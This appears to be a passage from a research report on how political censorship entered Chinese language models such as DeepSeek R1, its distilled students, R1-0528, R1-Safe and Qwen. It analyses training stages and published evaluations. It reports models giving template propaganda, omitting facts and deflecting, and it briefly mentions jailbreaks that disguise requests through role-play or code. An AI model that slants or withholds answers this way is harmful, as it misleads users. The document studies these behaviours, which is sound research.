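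RL would also have needed some empty traces to reinforce. If R1 wrote 16 responses to each question, as in the first RL stage, and skipped its reasoning 1 per cent of the time, about 15 per cent of questions would get at least one response with an empty trace (1 − 0.99¹⁶). If it skipped its reasoning 5 per cent of the time, 56 per cent of questions would. At the first stage's rate of 32 questions per step, the 400 steps with the harmlessness reward would cover only 12,800 questions of all kinds. It is therefore more likely that SFT introduced the empty traces and RL increased their frequency than that RL alone produced them.

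DeepSeek could check this by searching the main SFT data for political questions answered without reasoning and comparing how often Dev3 and R1 produce empty reasoning traces. If Dev3 usually reasoned about political questions, the final RL stage would be the likely cause of the missing reasoning.

Outside researchers can look for indirect signs of the cause in the released R1. If a harmlessness reward penalised risky reasoning traces, R1 should also produce empty traces on requests about violence or crime, whereas SFT examples limited to politics would mainly affect political questions. Researchers could strengthen the evidence by also training two copies of a small reasoning model with the same harmlessness reward, scoring the whole response from one copy and only the final answer from the other. If only the first copy stopped reasoning about sensitive questions, that would show that a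 reward like DeepSeek's can produce the pattern, though not that it did so in R1.

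## The smaller models distilled from R1

DeepSeek released the 671-billion-parameter R1 together with six smaller models distilled from it, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It trained the smaller models by SFT alone, apparently on the same examples it had used for R1's main SFT stage. If so, they are the closest public substitute for Dev3, the unreleased checkpoint from just before R1's final RL stage.

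### How DeepSeek made the students

DeepSeek trained four Qwen models and two Llama models for two or three passes through about 800,000 examples. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that no RL followed. The company expected RL to improve the models substantially, but it wanted to demonstrate distillation and left RL to other researchers. DeepSeek therefore never trained these smaller models with the harmlessness reward it used for R1.

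DeepSeek calls all six starting models base models, but Meta had already post-trained the largest, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as a chat model.

DeepSeek gives two accounts of where the examples came from. In its section on distillation, it says that R1 generated them. In its training settings, it instead refers to the set described for R1's own main SFT stage, which it built from Dev2's technical solutions and V3's general data before R1 was finished. The second account is more detailed, and the size of the set matches. If that account is correct, the smaller models learned from the same material as R1, not from R1's answers.

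If the finished R1 had written the examples, it would probably have given its template answers to any political questions among them. A student model that doesn't give template answers would then show only that DeepSeek had included few political questions.

### Results on the prompts that R1 censored

Naseh and colleagues gave all six students the 10,030 English prompts they had selected because R1 censored them. The last column of the table counts answers in which the student wrote some reasoning but ended with a refusal or a template. The counts are rounded from the published percentages.

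| Student | Starting model | Censored prompts | Censored after some reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 26 (0.26%) | 25 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29 (0.29%) | 26 |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 29 (0.29%) | 28 |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 30 (0.30%) | 23 |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 25 (0.25%) | 25 |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 15 (0.15%) | 15 |

Most of the censored prompts concerned the Tiananmen killings. The reasoning was not always relevant to the prompt. When asked how questions about Tiananmen affected "virtual citizen credits", one distilled model identified itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its reasoning trace, referred the user to the official documentation, and then gave the same stock apology as R1 and V3.

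The distilled Qwen models censored barely more than the smaller distilled Llama model, even though Alibaba's Qwen models might already have had political controls. Naseh and colleagues did not report results for the models before distillation, which would have shown whether any of these refusals were already there.

### The inference to R1's final RL stage

If R1 and the distilled models trained on the same SFT examples, those examples alone are unlikely to explain why R1 censored so much more. The final RL stage is the obvious remaining difference. This fits DeepSeek's statement that safety RL made R1 refuse some questions in Chinese SimpleQA.

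However, R1 was also much larger than the students and had a different starting model, V3-Base. A control that V3-Base had learned in pre-training would appear in R1 but not in the students. Pre-training is an unlikely source of R1's refusals and empty reasoning traces, but it might have made V3-Base quicker to learn official templates from a few SFT examples.

DeepSeek might also have left political examples out of the students' data but kept them in R1's, in which case the students would provide no evidence about RL. The company does not describe any such filtering. If it left these examples out of both sets, the case for RL is stronger, because R1 could not have learned its templates in main SFT.

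Alternatively, the shared set may have contained political examples, but too few among its 800,000 to have much effect on the smaller models. They would probably have had little effect on R1 too, although a larger model may learn more from rare examples. In that case, SFT would have given R1 a weak control, and RL would have strengthened it.

If Dev3 censored 0.3 per cent of its answers, the highest rate among the students, RL would at first have had few censored answers to reinforce. Only about 5 per cent of groups of 16 answers would have contained one (1 − 0.997¹⁶), and DeepSeek applied the harmlessness reward for only 400 steps. To reach R1's rate from there, DeepSeek would probably have needed many political questions among its RL prompts. Otherwise, Dev3 must already have censored more than the students did.

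Finally, the students' earlier training might have overridden the political examples. Llama, for instance, had been pre-trained on American data, and the 70B version had also been trained to answer as a chat assistant. Naseh and colleagues' experiment with added examples provides some evidence on this.

### Adding censored examples on purpose

In Naseh and colleagues' experiment, 30 censored answers about Taiwan added to 1,000 reasoning examples were enough to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct censor 95.5 per cent of other questions about Taiwan, according to GPT-4.1, which judged the answers. The researchers also trained versions with fewer added examples. With ten, the rate depended on which ones they chose:

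| Ten added examples | Test questions censored |
|---|---|
| Random questions with template answers | 82.0% |
| Questions covering ten different subtopics, with template answers | 84.5% |
| Questions with one fixed refusal | 98.5% |

Naseh and colleagues suggest that the fixed refusal worked best because a model can easily memorise a single repeated sentence.

The added examples had little effect on the benchmarks. Adding 30 examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples used for training lowered the model's score on MATH-500 from 84.6 to 81.2 per cent, but raised its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 41.9 to 43.4 per cent. The model also solved six of the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, up from five. Adding a single example lowered the MATH-500 score to 81.0 per cent, so the drop did not grow with the number of examples.

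The more Taiwan examples the researchers added, the more often the model also censored questions from ten other sensitive categories, which none of the added examples covered. A developer would therefore not need examples for every forbidden topic. Since the distilled models censored so few prompts in any category, their training data probably contained few effective political examples of any kind.

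Scaled up to the size of DeepSeek's training set, the 30 examples would become about 23,400, or 13 per cent of its general examples. But the number needed may not grow in proportion to the size of the set. A few dozen or a few hundred might be enough if a model learns a pattern from a fixed number of examples, though DeepSeek might need thousands if the other examples weaken the pattern.

The mix of data also makes the estimate uncertain. Naseh and colleagues' 1,000 original examples were reasoning problems, whereas DeepSeek's set also included many ordinary questions and answers, which might have taught the students to answer political questions normally. Their experiment also used only one starting model, which differed from R1's and from every student's.

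The experiment makes it less likely that the students' earlier training kept them from learning the control. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already a finished chat model, yet it learned to censor the topic of Taiwan from a few examples. Five of DeepSeek's students started from base models, which had no comparable chat training to overcome.

### Distillation without political examples

A 2026 study by CTGT, an American AI company, tested whether a student model would pick up its teacher's political controls from training examples on unrelated topics. The company trained versions of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS on finance problems, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. It then compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one about another country. One pair covers the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine.

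Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100. CTGT's founder, cgorlla, reports in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* that V4 Flash's scores differed by 45.45 points between the China questions and their counterparts in the main political group. Every student stayed within one point of its starting model. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.948 with 96 human ratings.

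Readers of the post objected that the result was obvious, because the finance data contained nothing sensitive about China. The test was still worth running, because in experiments on "subliminal learning", student models have picked up a teacher model's preference for owls from sequences of numbers alone. This happened when the teacher and student came from the same model family, but V4 Flash and GPT-OSS come from different families.

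Semafor's headline, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, overstates the finding. CTGT did not remove a control from any model, since the student models never had one. Semafor does note that the study covers only one pair of models and does not establish why the control failed to transfer.

R1's students also started from models outside the DeepSeek family, so CTGT's result suggests that mathematics and code examples would not have given them R1's political controls, even if a politically controlled model had written them. If distillation made a student refuse political questions, the likely source was SFT examples that contained political questions or refusals.

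### Political refusals in the 70B student

Rager and colleagues found that the Llama 70B student also refused questions about Xinjiang, the Chinese political system, the COVID-19 pandemic and censorship. Llama-3.3-70B, the model DeepSeek started from, did not refuse these topics, which suggests that the distillation caused the refusals.

The comparison is imperfect because the program searches each model separately for topics, so the two models may not have received the same requests. It also used a different kind of opening for Llama-3.3-70B, which does not write reasoning traces. The student also refused some subjects unrelated to China that Llama-3.3-70B answered, including academic dishonesty and environmental destruction. Some of the political refusals may therefore reflect a general increase in caution, but that would not explain the official Chinese positions that the student also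 gave without reasoning.

Reports from early users are less useful. Rager and Bau do not specify which DeepSeek model their early users tried. Many people who ran "R1" at home were probably using a student, because the full model is too large for an ordinary computer. Human Rights in China described a local copy that repeated propaganda, and this may have been a student. However, Fortune's reporters got answers about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs from an 8B student.

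### Why the results differ

Naseh and colleagues measured how often the Llama 70B student censored a fixed set of prompts, while Rager and colleagues searched the same model for topics it refused. Such a search can produce a long list even if the model answers most political questions.

But searching alone does not explain the difference. If each request had failed independently at the 0.15 per cent rate Naseh and colleagues found, a topic would have reached the program's threshold of three failures in six about once in 15 million tries. The distilled model must have been far more likely to refuse under some of Rager and colleagues' conditions.

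The prompts are one possible reason. About nine-tenths of Naseh and colleagues' prompts were posts from Reddit and Twitter. In Rager and colleagues' program, the 70B student listed sensitive topics and then wrote its own requests about them. The program also counted refusals to write these requests. A student might decline to write a direct request about Xinjiang but answer a rambling post that mentions it.

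The conversation format could matter more, because it can affect whether a student model reasons at all. When the student model that Rager and colleagues tested refused, its reasoning trace was nearly always empty. In Naseh and colleagues' tests, the student models almost always reasoned. The answer about "virtual citizen credits" has a marker that closes the reasoning but none that opens it, possibly because the format supplied the opening marker.

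When Naseh and colleagues led R1 to reason before answering, it censored only 2.1 per cent of the prompts. If the format did make the students reason too, the relevant comparison might be between that figure and the students' rate of at most 0.3 per cent, which would leave a much smaller difference to attribute to R1's final RL stage.

Language is another possible reason. Naseh and colleagues tested the students only in English. They also tested R1 in other languages, and its rate was almost the same in Chinese as in English but fell to 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. DeepSeek says the general SFT examples were mainly in Chinese and English. If the political examples were mostly in Chinese, the students could be more restricted in Chinese than in English.

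The results also depend heavily on how answers are scored. Enkrypt AI, a company that tests AI systems for security problems, asked the Llama 8B student about 12 historical incidents. It reported that the student refused far less often than DeepSeek's chat model but had a "bias rate" of 30.57 per cent, mostly for pro-China slants. Naseh and colleagues found that the same student censored its answers to 0.25 per cent of their prompts. A fluent answer that favours Beijing could count as biased in Enkrypt AI's test but as uncensored in the test by Naseh and colleagues. Twelve incidents are too few to support a reliable percentage, and without the same test on Llama-3.1-8B, the slant cannot be attributed to DeepSeek's examples.

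The stock apology is the clearest sign that SFT contributed to the control. Llama and Qwen had probably not learned DeepSeek's exact wording before distillation, and the students had no RL, so at least some of DeepSeek's SFT examples probably contained the apology. The students' tendency to use it for Tiananmen suggests that some of those examples were political. If R1 trained on the same set, its political control probably began in SFT, before the harmlessness reward could strengthen it.

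## R1-0528 and DeepSeek-R1-Safe: tighter controls by retraining

On 28 May 2025, DeepSeek released R1-0528, an updated version of R1. It answered political questions in Chinese far less openly than the original had four months earlier. DeepSeek built both versions on V3-Base, so if the difference is in the weights, it must come from post-training.

### The shared base model

ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, says in its release post that R1-0528 uses the same base model as R1 and that DeepSeek changed only the post-training method. Zhitong Finance's *Deepseek-R1-0528 Update Official Detailed Explanation* (2025) reports the same from DeepSeek's own announcement, which names the base model as V3 from December 2024 and credits the improvement to more computing power in post-training. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 70 to 87.5 per cent, and the model reasoned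 for longer, using about 23,000 tokens per question instead of 12,000.

DeepSeek has said little else about the retraining. *DeepSeek R1's update leads all open models* lists the fine-tuning data and methods as undisclosed. Whether DeepSeek started again from V3-Base or continued training the finished R1, the pre-training text is the same. That text may well have supplied the official phrases in R1-0528's answers, but it cannot explain why R1-0528 uses them more often than R1 does.

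ModelScope also reproduces the system prompt from DeepSeek's website and app, which gives only the assistant's name, its maker and the date. If that prompt is complete, hidden instructions did not cause the political answers users saw on the website and app.

### SpeechMap's counts

The main figures come from SpeechMap, a volunteer project that tests whether models will write contentious speech on request. Its pseudonymous developer, xlr8harder, publishes all the data. A language model classifies each response as complete, evasive or a denial (an open refusal). Template answers usually count as evasive.

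SpeechMap put 50 politically sensitive questions about China to several Chinese models in Chinese, English and Finnish. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, reported these results for the questions in Chinese:

| Model | Released | Complete answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 52% (26 of 50) |
| R1 | January 2025 | 30% (15 of 50) |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 2% (1 of 50) |

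If SpeechMap asked each question once, the fall from 15 to 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance. An exact test on the paired answers gives a p-value of at most 0.0005. The fall from V3 to R1 is less certain, because its p-value could be between 0.001 and 0.12, depending on how many questions both models answered.

The China Media Project calls V3 the base model of the other two, but the V3 that answered half the questions must be the chat model, which had its own post-training. Only the comparison between R1 and R1-0528 comes close to showing what DeepSeek changed between versions of the same product.

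The judge is one source of error. In 2026, SpeechMap replaced GPT-4o with Grok 4.1 Fast as the judge and re-rated about 569,000 old responses from 269 models. Only about 5 per cent of the verdicts changed, and the overall share of complete answers stayed at about 64 per cent. But roughly a third of the "evasive" verdicts changed, and 23 per cent became "complete". At that rate, R1-0528 might have had up to 12 complete answers instead of one, though R1's count would probably have risen too. SpeechMap describes "evasive" as the hardest category to judge.

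A complete answer is also not necessarily frank. Colville's *China Chatbot 20* gives the example of a request for a satirical essay about the number of surveillance cameras in China. A model can satisfy the judge by mocking many things about Chinese society without mentioning the loss of privacy.

The company or software running a model can also affect its score. After SpeechMap reported a drop in the score of xAI's Grok 4 Fast, xAI changed the system prompt that its service adds to every conversation. According to SpeechMap, the reasoning version's score then rose from 77.5 to 94.1 per cent, without any reported retraining. The China Media Project does not name the host for the DeepSeek models.

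The conversation format could have distorted the comparison between R1 and R1-0528 in particular. R1 answered most sensitive questions fully when Naseh and colleagues made it reason first. According to ModelScope, users no longer need to force R1-0528 to begin reasoning. If a host forced reasoning for R1 but not for R1-0528, R1 would look more open than it is by default, and the measured change would be too large.

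### Template answers in the two versions

The China Media Project's researchers also ran their own tests on the models, so the result depends less on SpeechMap's judge. In February 2025, they had found that the original R1 usually discussed sensitive questions at length but left out certain facts, avoided sensitive terms or dismissed criticism as "bias". It sometimes gave template answers. R1-0528 tended to make fewer points and to sound like a Party spokesperson. When asked to list China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea, R1 had answered in detail with a slight official slant, while R1-0528 began by stating that China's claims were well grounded in history and law.

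Some of the new template answers were responses to questions unrelated to China. The researchers asked R1-0528 about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University. It replied in detail in English, but in Chinese it said that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States. They saw similar differences for questions about Boris Johnson's time in office, the Israel-Gaza conflict and freedom of expression in India. A list of topics forbidden in China would not cover all of these, so the model seems to have learned a more general habit of answering political questions in Chinese like a Foreign Ministry spokesperson.

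In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than R1 on SpeechMap's questions about China. There were exceptions, and both versions gave a template answer in English about Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian-administered territory that China claims. *DeepSeek's updated R1 AI model is more censored, test finds* quotes SpeechMap's developer as calling R1-0528 the "most censored DeepSeek model yet for criticism of the Chinese government". This broader claim is hard to reconcile with the overall result in English, and fits the answers in Chinese much better.

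Political examples or reward labels that were mostly in Chinese would explain this difference between languages better than longer reasoning training would. If longer reasoning training had made R1-0528 more evasive as a side effect, its English answers should have become more evasive too. The examples or labels could have entered through SFT, RL or both. The stock phrases suggest SFT, but R1 already produced some of them, so a stronger harmlessness reward could have made them more common without new examples.

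### Why DeepSeek might have tightened the control

The China Media Project attributes the change to pressure that followed DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025 and attended a symposium chaired by Xi Jinping in mid-February. By the end of that month, 72 local governments were adapting DeepSeek's models for their services. In March the company released an updated chat model, V3-0324, which SpeechMap found more evasive than the original V3. Colville mistakenly calls this release a version of R1, but DeepSeek's change log lists it as an update to V3.

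The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. No government instruction to DeepSeek is public, and the company could have acted on its own, for example to help business customers pass the safety tests required for a public service. The shared base model is evidence of where the change entered training, but not of whether officials, customers or DeepSeek's own staff asked for it.

### The US government's evaluation

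The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and DeepSeek's later V3.1 on 30 September 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. It compared the three models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*, the political test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics.

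*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 scored 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, while the American models scored 2 to 3 per cent. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the outcome as four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers as in the American models' answers.

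NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, explains how the score is calculated. Each question comes with a set of Party talking points, and the score is the average percentage of them that the model's answer agrees with. A plain refusal agrees with none, so on this definition a model that refused every question would score zero.

CAISI's measure is therefore almost the opposite of SpeechMap's, which counts how often a model does what the user asked. CAISI counts how much official narrative an answer contains, so a low score does not mean that the model answers freely. A template answer that repeats one talking point and ignores the others could also score fairly low.

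According to Ticong, CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, which rules out any effect from DeepSeek's deployment filter, as SpeechMap's evidence could not. By December, CAISI had extended its test to more questions and to Spanish and Arabic, and NIST described R1-0528 as "the most censored PRC model" it had tested, a group that included the original R1. SpeechMap and CAISI, using different questions and measures, thus both found R1-0528 stricter than the original. On the extended test, R1-0528 agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as the Kimi model. NIST warns against comparing these scores with those from September.

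Another result makes it less likely that DeepSeek just made R1-0528 more cautious about everything. NIST calls it the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, yet under a common jailbreak it still complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. R1's rate could have been at most 6 percentage points higher. Jailbreaks are a harder test than plain questions, so this does not rule out more caution elsewhere, but general safety training was clearly limited.

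President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and look for signs that they follow the Party line. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented CAISI's report as proof that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a supporter who saw the report as confirming earlier warnings. This political assignment could have influenced which questions and talking points CAISI chose, and so the gap it found between Chinese and American models. It is less likely to have influenced the ranking of R1-0528 above R1, which served no obvious political purpose.

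*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Chinese, and DeepSeek refused most often. If the testers used the official chat services, deployment filters could explain why these results differ from CAISI's, since Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek's service blocked similar numbers of queries in English and Chinese.

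### DeepSeek's releases after R1-0528

On CAISI's measure, political control fell between R1-0528 and V3.1, which DeepSeek released in August 2025. NIST named R1-0528 the most censored of the models CAISI had tested, which included V3.1. The size of the fall is harder to judge because V3.1 can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and that choice can affect results a great deal. SpeechMap found that another such model, xAI's Grok 4.20, scored 98.2 per cent with reasoning and 62.6 per cent without.

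DeepSeek has since released V3.2 (December 2025), V4 (April 2026) and V4.1 Flash (September 2026). V4 Pro still showed political control in the 2026 repeat of the state media study, as did V4 Flash in CTGT's test. Neither test included R1-0528, so neither can show whether control has tightened or loosened since May 2025.

V4 Pro's English answers were nearly as favourable to China as its Chinese ones, whereas R1-0528 had been relatively open in English. This may be a sign that the control has spread to English, but the results are not directly comparable because the V4 Pro test measured how favourable the answers were and the R1-0528 test measured whether the model did what the user asked.

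Two other official or quasi-official tests from 2026 do not supply the missing evidence. CAISI ran V4 Pro on hardware it rented in April, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports only on capability and cost. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) includes a DeepSeek model but compares countries rather than successive versions of a model.

DeepSeek's change log lists another pair of models that could serve as a natural experiment. The 31 July 2026 version of V4 Flash has the same architecture and size as the April preview and was "only re-post-trained". Anyone with both sets of weights could ask each model SpeechMap's 50 questions in Chinese, and any difference in their answers would again come from post-training.

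Testing through DeepSeek's API would be less reliable, because the company reuses model names. The name "deepseek-reasoner" first referred to R1, then R1-0528, then V3.1 and its successors, and finally V4 Flash. When DeepSeek retired V4 Flash in September 2026, it redirected requests for that model to V4.1 Flash. A researcher who repeats an old test under the same name may be testing a different model.

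DeepSeek does not seem to think the weights alone are enough protection. Since November 2026, it has advised developers who offer a public service to turn on the API's optional safety check and do their own content review and registration. A company that relies on such checks has less need to train every control into the model, although the rules for public services still require the model itself to pass.

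### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that they had retrained to be safer, with political content as one of the targets. Huawei used 1,000 of its Ascend chips to train the model, Baptista reports for Reuters. Liang had studied at the university, but neither he nor DeepSeek appeared to be involved. The developers published the model on several sites, including GitHub and ModelScope, according to TechRepublic's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules*.

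Huawei advertised R1-Safe's political controls as a feature, whereas outsiders have to infer from R1-0528's answers that DeepSeek tightened its controls. R1-Safe also shows that a company can add political controls to another developer's published weights without access to the original training data.

Huawei describes the model as "nearly 100% successful" against common kinds of harmful content. According to Baptista's report, the figure covers toxic speech and incitement to illegal acts as well as politics, though headlines applied it to politics alone. If political questions made up a reasonable share of the test, a nearly perfect total leaves little room for failures on them. The figure does not show whether the model refused those questions or gave official narratives, since either could count as a success.

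The model's success rate in blocking requests fell to 40 per cent when testers disguised them with role-play, invented scenarios or code. Huawei put its overall defence rate at 83 per cent, 8 to 15 per cent better than several other models, including the original R1. If those gaps are percentage points, R1 scored between 68 and 75 per cent on the same test.

DeepSeek's external filter did far better against jailbreaks in the company's own tests, though those tests used different questions and attacks. A filter has an advantage against disguised requests because it can check the finished answer, which may be plainly political even when the question was not. This is a good reason for a company with a retrained model to keep a filter too.

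DeepSeek-R1-Safe lost less than 1 per cent of R1's general ability, according to Huawei. This is plausible, since training a much smaller model on censored examples barely changed its benchmark scores in the experiment by Naseh and colleagues. A developer can apparently tighten political control without making a model noticeably worse at other tasks, so good benchmark results don't show that a new release's political answers are unchanged.

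R1-Safe is weaker evidence of when DeepSeek's own controls entered training. Its starting model already censored most political questions, so Huawei was reinforcing an existing behaviour. The announcement shows that further training can strengthen this behaviour, but it does not separate the effects of SFT from those of RL. Huawei's overall scores also do not show how much control the retraining added on politics specifically. Researchers could measure this by giving R1 and R1-Safe the same political questions in Chinese, on the same hardware and with the same conversation format.

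## Qwen from QwQ-32B to Qwen3.8

Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, in March 2025. Naseh and colleagues ran it locally on the 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored, and it clearly refused only 13 (0.13 per cent). The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's chat site.

### QwQ-32B with and without Alibaba's service

Of the models discussed so far, QwQ-32B most clearly separates the effect of the weights from that of the filter. R1 censors political questions even on a private machine, so a refusal in DeepSeek's app could come from the weights or from a filter. QwQ-32B's weights almost never refused these prompts, so they can explain only an occasional refusal on the site. If each prompt had an independent 0.13 per cent chance of refusal, a test of 100 prompts would produce five or more refusals less than once in three million tests. Nearly all of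 the site's extra strictness must therefore come from something Alibaba added around the model.

Alibaba most likely added an input filter to its service. In March 2025, the service blocked 16 of 80 sensitive English queries at least once, and most of the blocks came before the question reached the model. A hidden system prompt could also have made QwQ-32B more cautious on the site, but it would not explain those blocks.

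The low count of 13 refusals is weaker evidence that the weights contain no political controls. Naseh and colleagues chose the prompts because R1 censored them, and nobody searched for prompts that QwQ-32B refuses. The prompts were also in English. The count covers only clear refusals, so the other 10,017 answers could include many official narratives. These limits matter less for the comparison with the site, because if Alibaba's service blocks a question that the local model answers, that is evidence of a filter however the tester chose the question.

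The result also suggests that pre-training did not give Qwen2.5-32B a strong habit of refusing such questions in English. QwQ-32B and the 32B student that DeepSeek distilled from R1 both started from that model, and the student censored only 30 of the same prompts. If pre-training had created such a habit, post-training at two different companies would have had to remove it. The Qwen team's announcement of QwQ-32B describes RL on mathematics and code, followed by a short stage with a general reward model, and little of that training is likely to have concerned politics.

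QwQ-32B was not typical of earlier Qwen models. *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* examined political controls in Qwen2's downloadable weights in 2024, although Naseh and colleagues call the later R1 the first case of "local censorship" that persists when users run a model privately. The Qwen2 paper's author routinely asks new models about the Tiananmen killings and, as a counterpoint, the Los Angeles riots, and reports that Chinese models always lose a point on the first question.

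Some early testers assumed that downloaded models had no political content controls. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* compared versions of Qwen, Baichuan and DeepSeek on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with the government-approved versions hosted in China. The questions included seven statements from a survey of Chinese political attitudes. ChinaTalk describes the Hugging Face versions as "uncensored", but the comparison needed to test whether they were.

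### Qwen3's open weights

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, and SpeechMap tested it the following month. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that SpeechMap found the open-weight Qwen3 models broadly censored on criticism of China. The censorship was most thorough in Chinese, but it was also present in English and, in some cases, in Finnish. These results differ sharply from the local QwQ-32B result.

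The two results may exaggerate the change between models, because SpeechMap's prompts are requests for contentious writing and it counts evasions as well as refusals, whereas the QwQ-32B figure counts only clear refusals. Nobody has published results for both models on the same questions.

The weaker effect in Finnish is more consistent with post-training in Chinese and English than with a general loss of knowledge. If Alibaba had removed facts about 1989 from the corpus, the model would lack them in every language. Behavior learned from Chinese and English examples might carry over only partly to Finnish.

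SpeechMap also recorded many API errors from Qwen-Max, Alibaba's commercial model, and interpreted them as another layer of censorship. This is plausible because Alibaba documents that its API moderates every request and returns an error when it blocks one. However, an overloaded server also returns errors, and Qwen-Max was a different model from the open-weight Qwen3 models. The evidence for a filter is therefore less direct than for QwQ-32B, where the local and hosted models had the same name.

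English-speaking users of later Qwen3 models also received official positions. In October 2025, the China Media Project (2025) asked Qwen3-Omni, a version that handles speech, whether negative international opinion about China is a national security risk. The project based the question on test prompts that China's internet regulator appears to have endorsed, and asked it three times in each language. The model gave template answers in English. Reporters Without Borders found in *Controlling information in the age of AI* that Qwen tended to write long and sometimes misleading answers where other chatbots refused.

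The China Media Project (2026) tested a newer Qwen model by asking about China's international reputation and supplying the opening words of the model's reasoning. The model listed the same instructions for itself on every run, then gave an answer with no negative points, citing China's achievements on climate change and other issues. The consistent list suggests a learned pattern, but the supplied opening implied that such instructions would follow and could have encouraged the positive answer. The Bau Lab's audit of R1 used a similar opening and has the same weakness.

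### Qwen3's published training stages

The Qwen3 technical report (2025) describes the main steps of training but does not explain how the Qwen team handled political questions. Pre-training used about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. The team labelled more than 30 trillion of them for "safety" and other qualities, and used the labels to filter and mix the data. It also had Qwen2.5 models write part of the corpus, including textbooks, instructions, and questions with answers.

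That synthetic text makes Qwen3's base models harder to interpret than V3-Base, for which DeepSeek says it used none. If Qwen2.5 gave official answers to any political questions in this material, Qwen3 could have learned those answers in pre-training.

Post-training of the two largest models had four stages:

| Stage | Method | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | SFT | Worked solutions in mathematics, code, logic and science, generated with QwQ-32B |
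| Reasoning RL | RL | 3,995 problems with checkable answers |
| Thinking mode fusion | SFT | Answers with and without reasoning, including writing, factual questions and role-play |
| General RL | RL | More than 20 kinds of task, scored by rules and reward models |

The first two stages are unlikely sources of political controls because, as in R1, their problems have checkable answers and seldom concern politics. QwQ-32B also rarely refused even political prompts, so its solutions probably contained few refusals to copy.

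The last two stages cover general conversation and are the more likely sources of political controls. They resemble R1's main SFT and final RL stages. One reward model in the general RL stage was trained on human preferences, and the team describes its aims as helpfulness, engagement and style. It would still have trained Qwen to repeat official narratives if the people ranking the answers preferred them.

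Reasoning weakened the political control in R1 but made no significant difference in the two Qwen3 models that Casademunt and colleagues tested. If Alibaba had put its political examples only among the answers without reasoning, reasoning should have weakened the control in Qwen3 too. The examples may have covered both modes, or general RL may have extended the control from one mode to the other.

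The team trained the six smaller models differently, first on answers that larger Qwen3 models wrote with and without reasoning. Each smaller model then wrote its own answers, and training brought its probabilities for every next token closer to those of a larger model. This can teach the smaller model how likely the larger one is to refuse, even if no refusal appears in the text.

If the prompts included political questions, this could transfer political controls much more effectively than DeepSeek's distillation did. Otherwise, transfer is less certain. Subliminal learning seems to depend on the student and teacher sharing starting weights, and Qwen3's students do not share them because they differ from their teachers in size.

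### Base and tuned models compared

Alibaba published base models for the six smaller Qwen3 sizes, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, but not for the two largest. Outsiders can therefore test whether a control appeared after pre-training only in the smaller models, by comparing their base and tuned versions. Because these models were distilled from a teacher model, a difference would not show whether the teacher had learned the control from SFT or RL.

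The few comparisons made so far are limited. Earlier tests of Qwen base models covered American partisanship and harmful requests but not Chinese politics. NewsAnarchist (2026) reports that the 9-billion-parameter base model of Qwen3.5, a later generation, gave accurate answers about Tiananmen, Falun Gong, and the "Tank Man" who stood in front of a column of tanks in 1989. The tuned model deflected the Tiananmen question with a stock line that its main function is to help.

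If this is correct, it is direct evidence that post-training added the deflection, because the base model's output included the facts. But the source is weak. NewsAnarchist is an aggregator that uses AI to write its summaries and advises readers to check the originals. It names three subjects but does not say how many times each prompt was run. The base model also completed raw text, while the tuned model presumably answered as an assistant, so the format could explain part of the difference.

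A stronger test would give both versions the same questions in the same format. It would also include a comparison event, such as the Gwangju killings, to allow for any general increase in caution. The quantity to measure is how much post-training changed the log-probability of refusal on the Chinese question, beyond its change on the comparison question:

[log P_tuned(refusal | Tiananmen) − log P_base(refusal | Tiananmen)] − [log P_tuned(refusal | Gwangju) − log P_base(refusal | Gwangju)]

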